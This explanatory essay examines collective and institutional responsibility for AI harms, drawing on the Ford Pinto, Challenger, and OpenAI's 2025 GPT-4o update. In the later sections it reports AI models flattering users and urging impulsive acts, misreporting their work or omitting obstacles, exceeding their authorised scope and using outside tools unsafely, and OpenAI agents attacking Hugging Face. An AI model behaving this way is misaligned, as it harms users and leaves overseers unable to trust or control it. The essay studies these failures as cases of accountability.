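# Collective and institutional responsibility for harms from AI development

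## Kinds of responsibility and how an AI company decides

Collective responsibility is the idea that a group, and not only the people in it, can be answerable for a harm. Philosophers have argued about it since at least the early twentieth century, often with wars, nations and corporations in mind. The same question now arises about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier lab decides which experiments to run and whether to release a model, hold it back or withdraw it. Many people contribute to such a decision, so when harm follows, it can be hard to find anyone who meant it, or even anyone who did something plainly wrong.

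A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A company named Marlow trains a general-purpose chatbot. While clearing out duplicate files, a data engineer deletes a batch of children's medical records that were not duplicates. A tester notices two strange answers about children's drug doses among 4,000 test questions and logs them as minor. A panel of safety advisers reads the test report, finds nothing in it about weapons or hacking, and recommends release. The chief executive approves. Three weeks later, nurses at a hospital that has bought access rely on the chatbot for doses, and eleven children fall seriously ill.

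### What "responsible" can mean

Who is responsible for the eleven children depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, legal liability, moral responsibility and the duties that come with a role.

Causal responsibility is the widest of these. The suggested test is whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that it belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. The deleted records, the chief executive's approval and the nurses' trust in the answers all pass, as does the "minor" label if a stronger warning would have stopped the release. The test identifies causes without ranking them, which suits accident investigators but settles very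 little about fault, since nobody would blame the nurses merely for being part of the causal chain.

Porter and colleagues distinguish being the author of an act from being open to moral sanction for it. The tester is the author of the "minor" label, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done. Philosophers call this backward-looking responsibility because it concerns who is answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for a harm that has already happened.

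Forward-looking responsibility is the task of repairing the harm or preventing the next one, whether or not anyone has been found at fault. Marlow has to warn its other hospital customers tonight, whoever made the mistake, and an engineer who joined last week may have to rebuild the missing records. The task often comes with a job, but it need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) lists as an open dispute whether the task should fall on those who caused the harm or on those best able to put it right. On the second view, a rival company would have a duty too if it had the only reliable method for finding such errors.

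Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction such as damages or a fine. The law treats companies as persons for this purpose, so Marlow may owe the families money even if no company can be morally guilty. The Alan Turing Institute's introductory guide, *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, separates liability from blame because fining an organisation does not settle whether it makes sense to blame organisations.

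The chatbot is a cause of the illness but, on the usual view, is not morally responsible for it. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they cannot choose to act otherwise. The question of moral responsibility therefore concerns the people and the company.

### The conditions for blaming a person

Blame ordinarily requires that a person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and had some control over the result. The philosopher R. S. Downie (1969) also required a morally faulty decision. These conditions are easy enough to establish when one driver runs a red light, but harder to establish in a large organisation.

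Knowledge of a risk can be divided among a company's employees. Marlow's tester saw the odd answers but did not know that hospitals were about to buy the product, while the sales staff knew about the hospitals but never saw the tests. Together, the two facts amounted to a warning, but nobody combined them. Machine learning adds a kind of ignorance that employees could not remove by sharing what they know. Because a model learns to reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, its makers are less sure of its outputs than they would be with ordinary software.

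A person can have partial control over a decision. The tester could not stop the release, and the advisers could only recommend. The chief executive could have stopped it, but the papers on his desk contained no reason to do so.

People at work mostly face narrower questions than moral ones, such as whether a file is a duplicate or whether a fault counts as minor. No one at Marlow deliberately chose to expose children to a risk.

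How much that excuses depends on how strict the standard for blame is. Stephen Sverdlik argued in 1987 that it is unfair to blame people for results they did not intend to produce. By that standard, almost nobody at a frontier lab would be to blame for an accident. That seems too generous, because we blame careless drivers who didn't intend any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker requirement, some moral fault short of bad intentions. Under that one the tester may be to blame, since two wrong doses for children are hard to call "minor".

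Even so, her lapse seems small compared with eleven children getting sick. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a large example. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it.

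### Sums, unorganised groups and organisations

Whether a group can be to blame when its members are not depends on the kind of group. Sometimes "they are responsible" just means that each member is responsible. If five engineers separately steal company secrets for their own profit, "the engineers are guilty" means that each of them is. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this kind of collective responsibility, because it involves only the responsibility of individuals. They disagree about whether a group can itself be responsible, beyond what its members contributed.

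Bystanders at an accident are an unorganised group, and so are safety researchers at rival labs who all think their employers release models too fast. They share a situation or an interest, but they have no procedure for deciding together, and nobody can commit the others to a course of action. They might well prevent a harm if they acted together. One of the harder questions about forward-looking responsibility is whether such people have a duty to form an organisation that can act.

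A company already has a procedure for making decisions. In 1987, Larry May proposed two conditions for calling an action collective. The members' relations must enable each of them to act in ways they could not manage alone, and some members must have authority to represent their own actions as the group's. Marlow meets both conditions. No employee could have trained and sold the chatbot alone, and the chief executive's approval counted as the company's because of the office he holds. May took this to be a fact about relations between people, not evidence of a separate being above them. David Cooper had observed in 1968 that a collective can survive a complete change of members. If Marlow replaced its entire staff over ten years, the families would still be suing the same company.

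### Lewis's individualism

Even if all of that is true, a company could still be the wrong sort of thing to be guilty. H. D. Lewis took this position in a 1948 article that is still the starting point for individualists. "It is the individual who is the sole bearer of moral responsibility," he wrote, and he called collective responsibility barbarous. Like the sociologist Max Weber before him, he denied that groups act as distinct from the individuals in them. He was also morally outraged at blaming people for what others had done.

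Lewis also held that people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. By that standard, nobody in the Marlow case is guilty, because the data engineer thought she was tidying up, the chief executive thought he was following procedure, and the company cannot think. The children's illness would then be a misfortune with legal consequences. An individualist can avoid this result by also blaming people for carelessness, even when they didn't know they were doing wrong, and can still hold that only individuals bear moral responsibility.

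His argument from fairness is the weaker of the two. Blaming Marlow does not imply blaming Marlow's receptionist, and whether a group's blame passes to its members, and to which of them, needs a separate argument. His claim about minds and intentions is harder to answer. Defenders of corporate blame reply that some organisations are group agents, which form judgements and aims through their own procedures and act on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 tests that reply. Porter and colleagues say the prevailing philosophical view is that institutions have moral agency, though for their own purposes they reduce that agency to the agency of the members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, most of those who write on collective responsibility are still debating whether it is possible.

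In practice, blaming the group may also dilute each member's share of the blame, much as bystanders do less when others are watching. The Alan Turing Institute defends collective responsibility by proposing to spell out individual duties more exactly, such as documenting where data came from and carrying out a thorough risk assessment. At Marlow, these duties would probably make the data engineer answerable, and perhaps the tester. They would not obviously cover the gap between the test log and the sales list, because comparing the two was nobody's job.

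### Who advises and who decides

Marlow's procedure simplifies a real one. Frontier labs publish safety frameworks that specify which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, and when one requires a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a release proceeds roughly as follows.

Researchers at OpenAI build a model, and testers run automated evaluations in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel judges whether the model has reached the "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, or the "Critical" level, which requires them during development as well.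 It can ask for deeper study, including work by outside experts. If the model has reached either level, the panel also receives a report on the planned safeguards, with evidence of how well each one works and an estimate of the remaining risk. It may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

The panel advises but cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the panel's members and chair and can decide without the panel, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI also made the board's Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can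 reverse those decisions. Ordinary employees cannot stop a release either, but they may request a summary of the test results, subject to limits for sensitive material, and report suspected breaches of the rules.

The people who know most about a model's faults therefore have the least control, and the person who decides depends on their summaries. Still, one identifiable person gives the go-ahead, which counts against the idea that responsibility disappears in a large lab. A chief executive who overruled a written warning from the panel would clearly meet the conditions of knowledge, control and choice. Responsibility is harder to assign when the documents the chief executive receives show no problems.

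OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Marlow's accident, which made eleven children sick, falls far below that threshold. The company has other safety measures for lesser harms, but the formal process through the Safety Advisory Group is meant for catastrophes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for compliance with Californian and European Union rules, sets a lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The details of who decides are in the earlier framework, which leaves the decision to accept risk to the company's leadership. The companion document is more definite about legal responsibility,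 as distinct from moral blame. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the European code.

Decisions about research follow a looser process. The 2025 framework mostly concerns releases, although it also covers significant AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) that only OpenAI's staff use. Its strictest rule also applies during development. If a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, OpenAI must halt development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's protections by stage, with isolated computing environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse once the public has access.

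OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No replacement appears to have come out by the start of December, and the old levels remain in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. In November, OpenAI released another model with that rating to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

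A procedure like this, carried out by people like Marlow's, raises three questions about the real cases. Can the company be to blame even when no individual member is? Would better motives have prevented the harm, given that nobody wished for it? Do ethics training and personal conscience ever affect the decision, or do they influence only people who can advise but not decide?

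## The Ford Pinto recall decision: a conscientious employee inside a routine

One way to test whether better motives would prevent a harm is to examine a case where the person in the relevant job already had them. Dennis Gioia coordinated vehicle recalls at the Ford Motor Company in the 1970s. He twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. He later became a professor of management, and in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013), a reprint of a 1992 article, he tried to work out why he had voted that way.

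### Two votes against a recall

Gioia joined Ford in the summer of 1972 with an engineering degree and an MBA. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and, in his business classes, had attacked companies for their indifference to society. When his friends asked why he was going to work for a company like that, he said he could do more to change business from the inside. A year later he was Field Recall Coordinator. Although the post was not senior, he tracked the incoming safety reports and made the first recommendation on possible recalls.

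Ford had developed the Pinto in about 25 months, when the industry average was 43, and had limited it to $2,000 and 2,000 pounds. The company was already preparing the factory tooling when crash tests showed that the fuel tank often ruptured at around 31 miles per hour. Eight of the eleven test cars had dangerous ruptures, and the other three had all been modified to protect the tank. One such change would have cost $11 a car. No federal rule on fuel tanks in rear-end collisions was yet in force, so Ford could legally sell the car without it.

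Gioia's office did not know about these tests when he took over. He inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. One involved the front wheels of 12 heavy trucks, and another involved the power-steering pumps of millions of cars. Reports about the Pinto came in slowly. A field representative wrote of cars "lighting up" in rear-end accidents, and one report included photographs of a burned Pinto in which several people had died. The photographs disturbed Gioia, but he filed the report without marking it as special.

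Later Gioia saw a burned Pinto at a depot where Ford inspected suspect parts and vehicles. He was so revolted that he brought the case to his department for review, although the file contained little information. His colleagues wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

The office looked at the Pinto again after it learned of the crash tests. This time the staff compared the car with other manufacturers' small cars and found it the worst of a bad group, though not by a wide margin. Gioia again voted with the others against a recall. He left Ford in 1975, three years before the company recalled the cars.

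### How the routine kept the question from arising

Gioia's explanation relies on the concept of a script, from cognitive psychology. A script is organised knowledge that a person uses both to recognise a kind of situation and to know how to act in it. A driver who sees brake lights ahead and slows down without deliberating is following a script. Scripts save a great deal of thought, and Gioia says he could not have done the recall job without them. He had so many similar cases that he sometimes confused the facts of one with another.

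Gioia's script cued him to treat a set of reports as a problem if the fault occurred often or if he could trace it directly to a cause. The Pinto fires met neither condition, because there were few reports and nobody had identified a part that had failed. Gioia suspects that there were few reports partly because people in the field did not at first assume that a part had failed, which would mean the two cues were not independent.

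A person using a script may never consider an unusual case because he doesn't notice that it is unusual. The Pinto reports resembled hundreds of others that Gioia had dismissed, and they fitted his idea of a normal accident, since everyone in the industry expected small cars to do badly in crashes. Marlow's tester did much the same when she found two wrong doses among 4,000 answers and logged them as minor.

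Ford's vocabulary may have made it harder still to see anything wrong. The legal office had forbidden public use of the word "problem", even in service bulletins, because it might sound like an admission of guilt, so staff wrote "condition" instead. The word "failure" was also forbidden.

At first, strong feeling did interrupt the routine. In his early months Gioia woke at night wondering whether he had left somebody at risk. He learned to suppress such worries because they made it hard to decide which cases to recommend, and eventually suppressing them became part of the job. The burned car at the depot still revolted him, but his revulsion led only to a meeting, where the staff deliberated using the same two cues as usual.

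The second cue depended partly on engineering and partly on what the company would accept. Malcolm Gladwell interviewed Gioia for the New Yorker in 2015, and according to the National Law Review, Gioia described how hard it was to find patterns in accident reports that pointed to a defective part. Rae (2015), in *New Yorker article*, a message to a system safety mailing list, replied that a "traceable cause" in Gioia's sense was a pattern that would create consensus for a recall. Gioia's colleagues had asked which cases would satisfy senior executives. If Rae is right, the threshold already included a guess about what senior managers wanted, so a recall coordinator could obey them without receiving an order.

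Gioia's account has a weak point. He says he remembers no strong ethical overtones to the case while he was at Ford, but he also remembers knowing that he could have recommended most of the vehicles on his list for recall on moral grounds, at the risk of being known as a "bleeding heart". So the moral question did occur to him about the list as a whole. The script better explains why he did not apply that question to the Pinto in particular than why he would have seen no moral question at all. He was also writing nearly twenty years later about conduct that his own students had condemned, and he concedes that his analysis might look self-serving.

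### The cost-benefit memo

Scripts play no part in the popular version of the Pinto case. Mark Dowie's investigative article *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) reported that Ford put off cheap improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found them unprofitable. The analysis put the cost of a fix at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It put the benefits at $49.5 million, counting 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned cars at $700. If people at Ford had decided on the basis of this calculation, their motives would have been terrible, and Gioia's state of mind would hardly matter.

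The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford staff wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went into production, so it cannot explain the design of the tank. They wrote it to support the company's objections to a proposed federal regulation. The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the Pinto's weakness was in rear-end collisions. Its figure of 12.5 million vehicles included those of every manufacturer. The value of a life came from the federal road-safety agency's estimate of what a death costs society, not from an estimate of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Gioia, citing Dowie, repeats the popular story when he discusses the design, but he does not mention the memo when he describes either of his votes.

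The Pinto was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on legal and moral blame, takes its statistics from Schwartz. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7 percent below the average for subcompact cars in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976. It did worse in rear-end collisions with fire, where its annual rate between 1975 and 1980 was 2.74 deaths, against 2.24 for comparable cars. Schwartz was wary of that comparison because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and because the later Pintos already had a safer design.

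Those figures bear on Gioia's first cue. The article gives the rates per million miles, which is surely a slip for a million cars. With two million Pintos on the road, a rate of 2.74 means about five and a half deaths a year, and 2.24 would have meant about four and a half. Nobody could have detected one extra death a year from the reports coming into an office with 100 other campaigns. The crash tests were better evidence because they showed how the tank failed, but when Gioia first voted, that evidence was in another part of the company.

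None of this clears Ford of blame. Its managers knew from the tests that tanks ruptured, and they were reluctant to spend even $11 a car because of the limits on cost and weight. Gioia also reports that people in the company believed "safety doesn't sell". In 1981 a California appeals court upheld damages for a burn victim and described Ford's institutional attitude as callous indifference to public safety. But an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide in the deaths of three teenage girls in a Pinto. Schwartz's correction removes the most damning document from the case but leaves open how good the motives of Ford's senior managers were.

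Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further. From original documents and interviews, they conclude that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. In their view, the Pinto was a routine outcome of separate units within the company, which were part of a network of other organisations. The federal agency's response to a consumer group's April 1974 petition for a recall supports them. The agency had no profits to protect, yet it did not find enough evidence of a defect. Lee and Ermann are persuasive that no single person weighed the whole matter, but several people still decided parts of it. Somebody declined the $11 change, and Gioia's office voted twice.

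### Challenger: when engineers did object

Engineers objected to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which makes it less likely that Ford merely lacked an employee who would insist on a recall. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets, and on the evening before the launch its engineers advised NASA to wait because they feared that cold weather would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rocket joints. NASA managers questioned their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the advice, and the seven people on board died the next day.

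In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so further damage caused less alarm. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. David Robinson raised a related worry about AI development in 2026, when he criticised trial and error at OpenAI.

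By the night of the launch decision, the engineers were arguing against a long series of decisions to accept the risk, some of them their own. Their data on cold weather were also less complete than NASA usually required in its reviews. Gioia had faced the same problem when he brought his colleagues a strong feeling but little evidence.

Gioia did not recognise the danger for what it was, whereas the Thiokol engineers recognised it and spoke up but had no authority over the decision. Individuals still mattered, because a NASA official had said during the discussion that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. A few Thiokol managers could therefore have stopped the launch by supporting their engineers.

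### Traits, issues and organisations

Researchers chose to study the Pinto and Challenger because they ended in disaster, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often character matters. The best source on that question is *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many earlier ones) by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño. It covered more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work and sorted the possible causes into traits of the person, features of the moral issue and features of the organisation.

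All three mattered. People who were more willing to manipulate others made more unethical choices, as did those who thought that right and wrong depend entirely on circumstances, while people with more developed moral reasoning made fewer. Employees also made fewer unethical choices when the potential harm was severe and when others agreed that the act was wrong, but more in organisations that expected people to look after themselves. The correlations with individual traits were mostly modest, so even a company that knew its employees' characters perfectly would predict their conduct rather poorly.

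The researchers were surprised to find that several of the causes predicted what people did better than what they intended to do. If unethical conduct always resulted from deliberation, one would expect the causes to predict intentions better. The researchers suggested that some unethical conduct is closer to an impulse, which fits Gioia's claim that he decided most cases without really thinking about them.

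His story also fits the findings about the issue itself. A few reports about strangers, with no agreed defect, gave him little reason to see a moral problem. Only the burned car at the depot, which made the harm vivid, moved him to act.

The meta-analysis is limited as evidence about cases like Gioia's because it reports correlations, and many of the underlying studies used questionnaires or invented scenarios. The studies also mostly concern acts that people can recognise as wrong, such as lying or stealing. Gioia's vote was a professional judgement that his whole department shared, and a survey of misconduct at Ford in 1974 would probably not have counted it. The meta-analysis shows that character makes some difference to ordinary misconduct, but it can't show how much character matters when nobody notices a moral choice.

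### Changing people or changing the system

Gioia expected little from exhortation, or from codes of ethics, which are too general to attach to any particular script. He preferred training in which a familiar sequence breaks off and the trainee has to stop and think. Whether ethics training changes conduct is a separate empirical question, but he was still proposing to change employees one at a time.

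The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein criticised that whole approach in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, and the "s-frame" treats it as a matter of the rules and incentives under which everyone acts. Both men had worked on individual-level remedies, such as nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, but they came to think the effects were usually small. They also argued that such remedies can weaken support for regulation and taxes, and that companies with an interest in the existing system encourage this focus on individuals. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

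The Pinto case offers some support for them. Car makers had strenuously opposed the federal standard on fuel tanks, but when it finally took effect, Ford built a safer design into the 1977 models without any recall coordinator having to notice a problem. A rule inside Ford could have helped earlier, such as one requiring the recall office to ask for all crash-test results whenever occupants burned to death after a low-speed collision. An unreflective coordinator would have followed that rule as readily as Gioia followed his two cues.

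Critics replied to Chater and Loewenstein that individual and systemic change depend on each other. Laws need voters and officials who want them, and some individual-level measures may build support for larger reforms instead of displacing it. The evidence on displacement is mixed. At Ford, too, somebody would have had to propose the rule about crash tests and defend its cost. Gioia rightly says that the company could not recall every car with a potential fault.

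### What good motives leave open

It is uncertain whether the motives in the Pinto case were good, so the case does not establish that motives played no part in the outcome. Gioia lists less flattering explanations of his conduct, including that his convictions were shallow, that he was afraid for his job, or that the company had won him over. In his defense, he owned a Pinto the whole time and then sold it to his sister, but this shows only that he did not believe the car was dangerous. He also describes himself as competing for recognition with other new MBAs. Such ambition is not malicious, but it can affect how hard a person looks for problems that would annoy his superiors if he raised them.

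Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as the deaths of some people who wear seat belts don't show that seat belts are useless. Gioia's case shows that this kind of harm can happen without ill will in the person who handles the reports, and that good general intentions may not prevent it, so a company that relied on hiring decent people would still be at risk. But a different motive might have been more effective.

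Gioia wanted to do the recall job well by its existing standards. He could also have wanted to know whether those standards suited rare but deadly fires. He might have asked the design engineers for their test results before the first vote, or asked at the second vote why being nearly as safe as other dangerous cars was good enough. MD+DI's *Inside the Cold Calculus of the Problem-Solving Engineer*, which summarises the Gladwell interview, reports that he thinks he might have made a huge difference. That may be too hopeful, because he had one vote and his colleagues were unmoved even after seeing the crash data.

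Routines also come from people with motives. Ford's lawyers banned the word "problem" to protect the company from liability, and the staff who later wrote "condition" didn't need to share that purpose. An investigator who finds only decent people following a procedure still has to ask who wrote it and why nobody changed it.

Gioia thinks his conduct was legal and probably met the professional standards of the time. For several years after he first taught the case to his MBA students, he still believed his decision had been right. He later came to believe he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

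The people who got the Pintos recalled worked largely outside the routine. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer, told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the Mother Jones article. The federal agency opened an investigation in August 1977, within days of the article's publication, and Ford agreed to a recall the following June. Copp evidently had the motive that Gioia's job had discouraged, and he helped bring about the recall through an article that was wrong about the memo.

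## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: can a company itself be to blame?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, and began to withdraw it four days later because it flattered users. The company published two explanations within a week of the withdrawal. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted a flattering chatbot, and the reviewers followed the usual procedure, much as Gioia's recall office had at Ford. The case therefore tests whether a company itself can be to blame, in addition to any employees who made mistakes.

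### How the update passed review

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to seek the user's approval even when that makes its answers worse. A company can cause it by accident during training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

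According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from 29 April, had attributed the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

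The company reviewed the new version in four ways. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced model designers had long conversations with the model, which they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide or health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

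The offline results were generally good, and the trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing named sycophancy as the problem. None of the release tests measured it either. Yet people at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and the company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

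OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on the testers' impressions. It went ahead because the trial users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday the staff monitoring it could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

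About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI admitted that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI did not identify anyone injured by the update, so it is accused mainly of being careless towards a very large number of people.

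OpenAI's position was in one respect worse than that of the imaginary company Marlow, whose chief executive saw no sign of trouble in his papers. The people who approved the GPT-4o update knew that some testers had doubts, but gave more weight to the numbers. It is unclear who these people were, because OpenAI wrote "we" throughout both explanations.

### A release that internal tests did stop

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision. It had planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

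Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in a Wall Street Journal interview that also appeared as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at staying within its instructions. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. But it wrote better, finished difficult tasks without help more often, and was less prone to "laziness", or giving up easily. Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from being lazy.

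In 2025 the tests favoured release and only the testers' impressions counted against it, whereas in 2026 the unfavourable evidence came from the tests themselves. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a release, and to act on testers' impressions even when the user trials looked good. Its conduct in 2026 fits the promise about deception, but it is still unknown whether OpenAI would act on testers' impressions if the test results were favourable.

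OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful by then. Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and it had paused training on its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also advertised the obedience that was now slipping. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the predecessor, described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Releasing a less obedient successor within weeks would have been embarrassing as well as risky.

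The standard was not absolute, either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's own safety summary, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This fault is similar to, but milder than, the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1, and somebody still had to judge how much of it was acceptable.

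### French: decisions that belong to the company

It is easy to say that OpenAI released one model and shelved another. The philosopher Peter French argued that such sentences, with a company as their subject, can be literally true because a company has what he called an internal decision structure. This structure consists of offices with different powers, and rules for when a decision by the people in those offices counts as the company's.

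According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter French identifies three features that make organised groups suitable for blame. They have mechanisms for choosing a course of action rationally, even if they sometimes fail to. They enforce standards of conduct on their members that are stricter than those that apply outside the group. And they have defined roles that allow individuals to exercise certain powers. OpenAI had all three features in April 2025. It had a sequence of tests leading to a decision, evaluations that its staff could not ignore, and separate roles for testers and for the people who approved releases.

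A structure of this kind allows two true descriptions of one event. Suppose a manager approved the update because she was tired and wanted to go home for the weekend. The company's reason, which anyone could find in its records, was that trial users liked the new version. French thought the company's reason was real, not shorthand for hers, because it would have been the same whoever held her job. He refused to extend collective blame to crowds and other loosely connected groups that merely share attitudes, because they have no such reasons.

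French explains how a decision comes to belong to a company, but he says less about whether the company understood what it was deciding. A firm could have defined roles, rules and strict discipline and still settle every release by rolling dice. The outcome would then belong to the company without reflecting any judgement on its part.

### List and Pettit: when a group agent is fit to be blamed

Christian List and Philip Pettit give a fuller account in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, an agent has states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it to change the world, and a capacity to process both and act on them. A group can have all of these without a mysterious group mind. At OpenAI, the accepted test results represented what the model was like, the goals in the company's policies motivated it, and the release procedure turned the two into action.

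Being an agent is not enough for blame, since a dog is an agent too. List and Pettit therefore add three conditions, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: a "grave matter", "full knowledge of guilt" and "full consent of the will". The wording resembles the Catholic definition of mortal sin.

It is fairly clear in hindsight that the GPT-4o decision was grave. Many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a model that agrees with everything is a bad adviser for someone in distress. OpenAI had not treated the decision as grave. It conceded that this use had not been a primary focus, and it did not announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

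It is harder to say whether OpenAI met the knowledge condition. If the condition means that a company must realise it is doing wrong, OpenAI probably did not meet it. But List and Pettit require only that the group can understand the moral considerations and has access to the evidence it needs to judge its options. OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy, researchers who understood the danger, and testers who had noticed something odd. It could have put these together, and failing to do so can be enough for blame, as it can be for a careless driver.

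Control means that the group's judgement about right and wrong can affect what it does. OpenAI could have withheld the update, since it was able to withdraw it within days. The most contested part of the theory is whether that control belonged to the company or only to its managers.

### The discursive dilemma

List and Pettit have another argument for treating a group as more than its members. It relies on the discursive dilemma, a voting puzzle in which a group's votes on the reasons for a decision conflict with its vote on the decision itself. The example that follows only illustrates the dilemma and does not describe how OpenAI decided on the GPT-4o update.

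Suppose a three-member panel has to decide whether to release a model. All three agree that the company should release it if and only if the tests are reliable and the results are within limits. They vote as follows.

| Member | Are the tests reliable? | Are the results within limits? | Should the company release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
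| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

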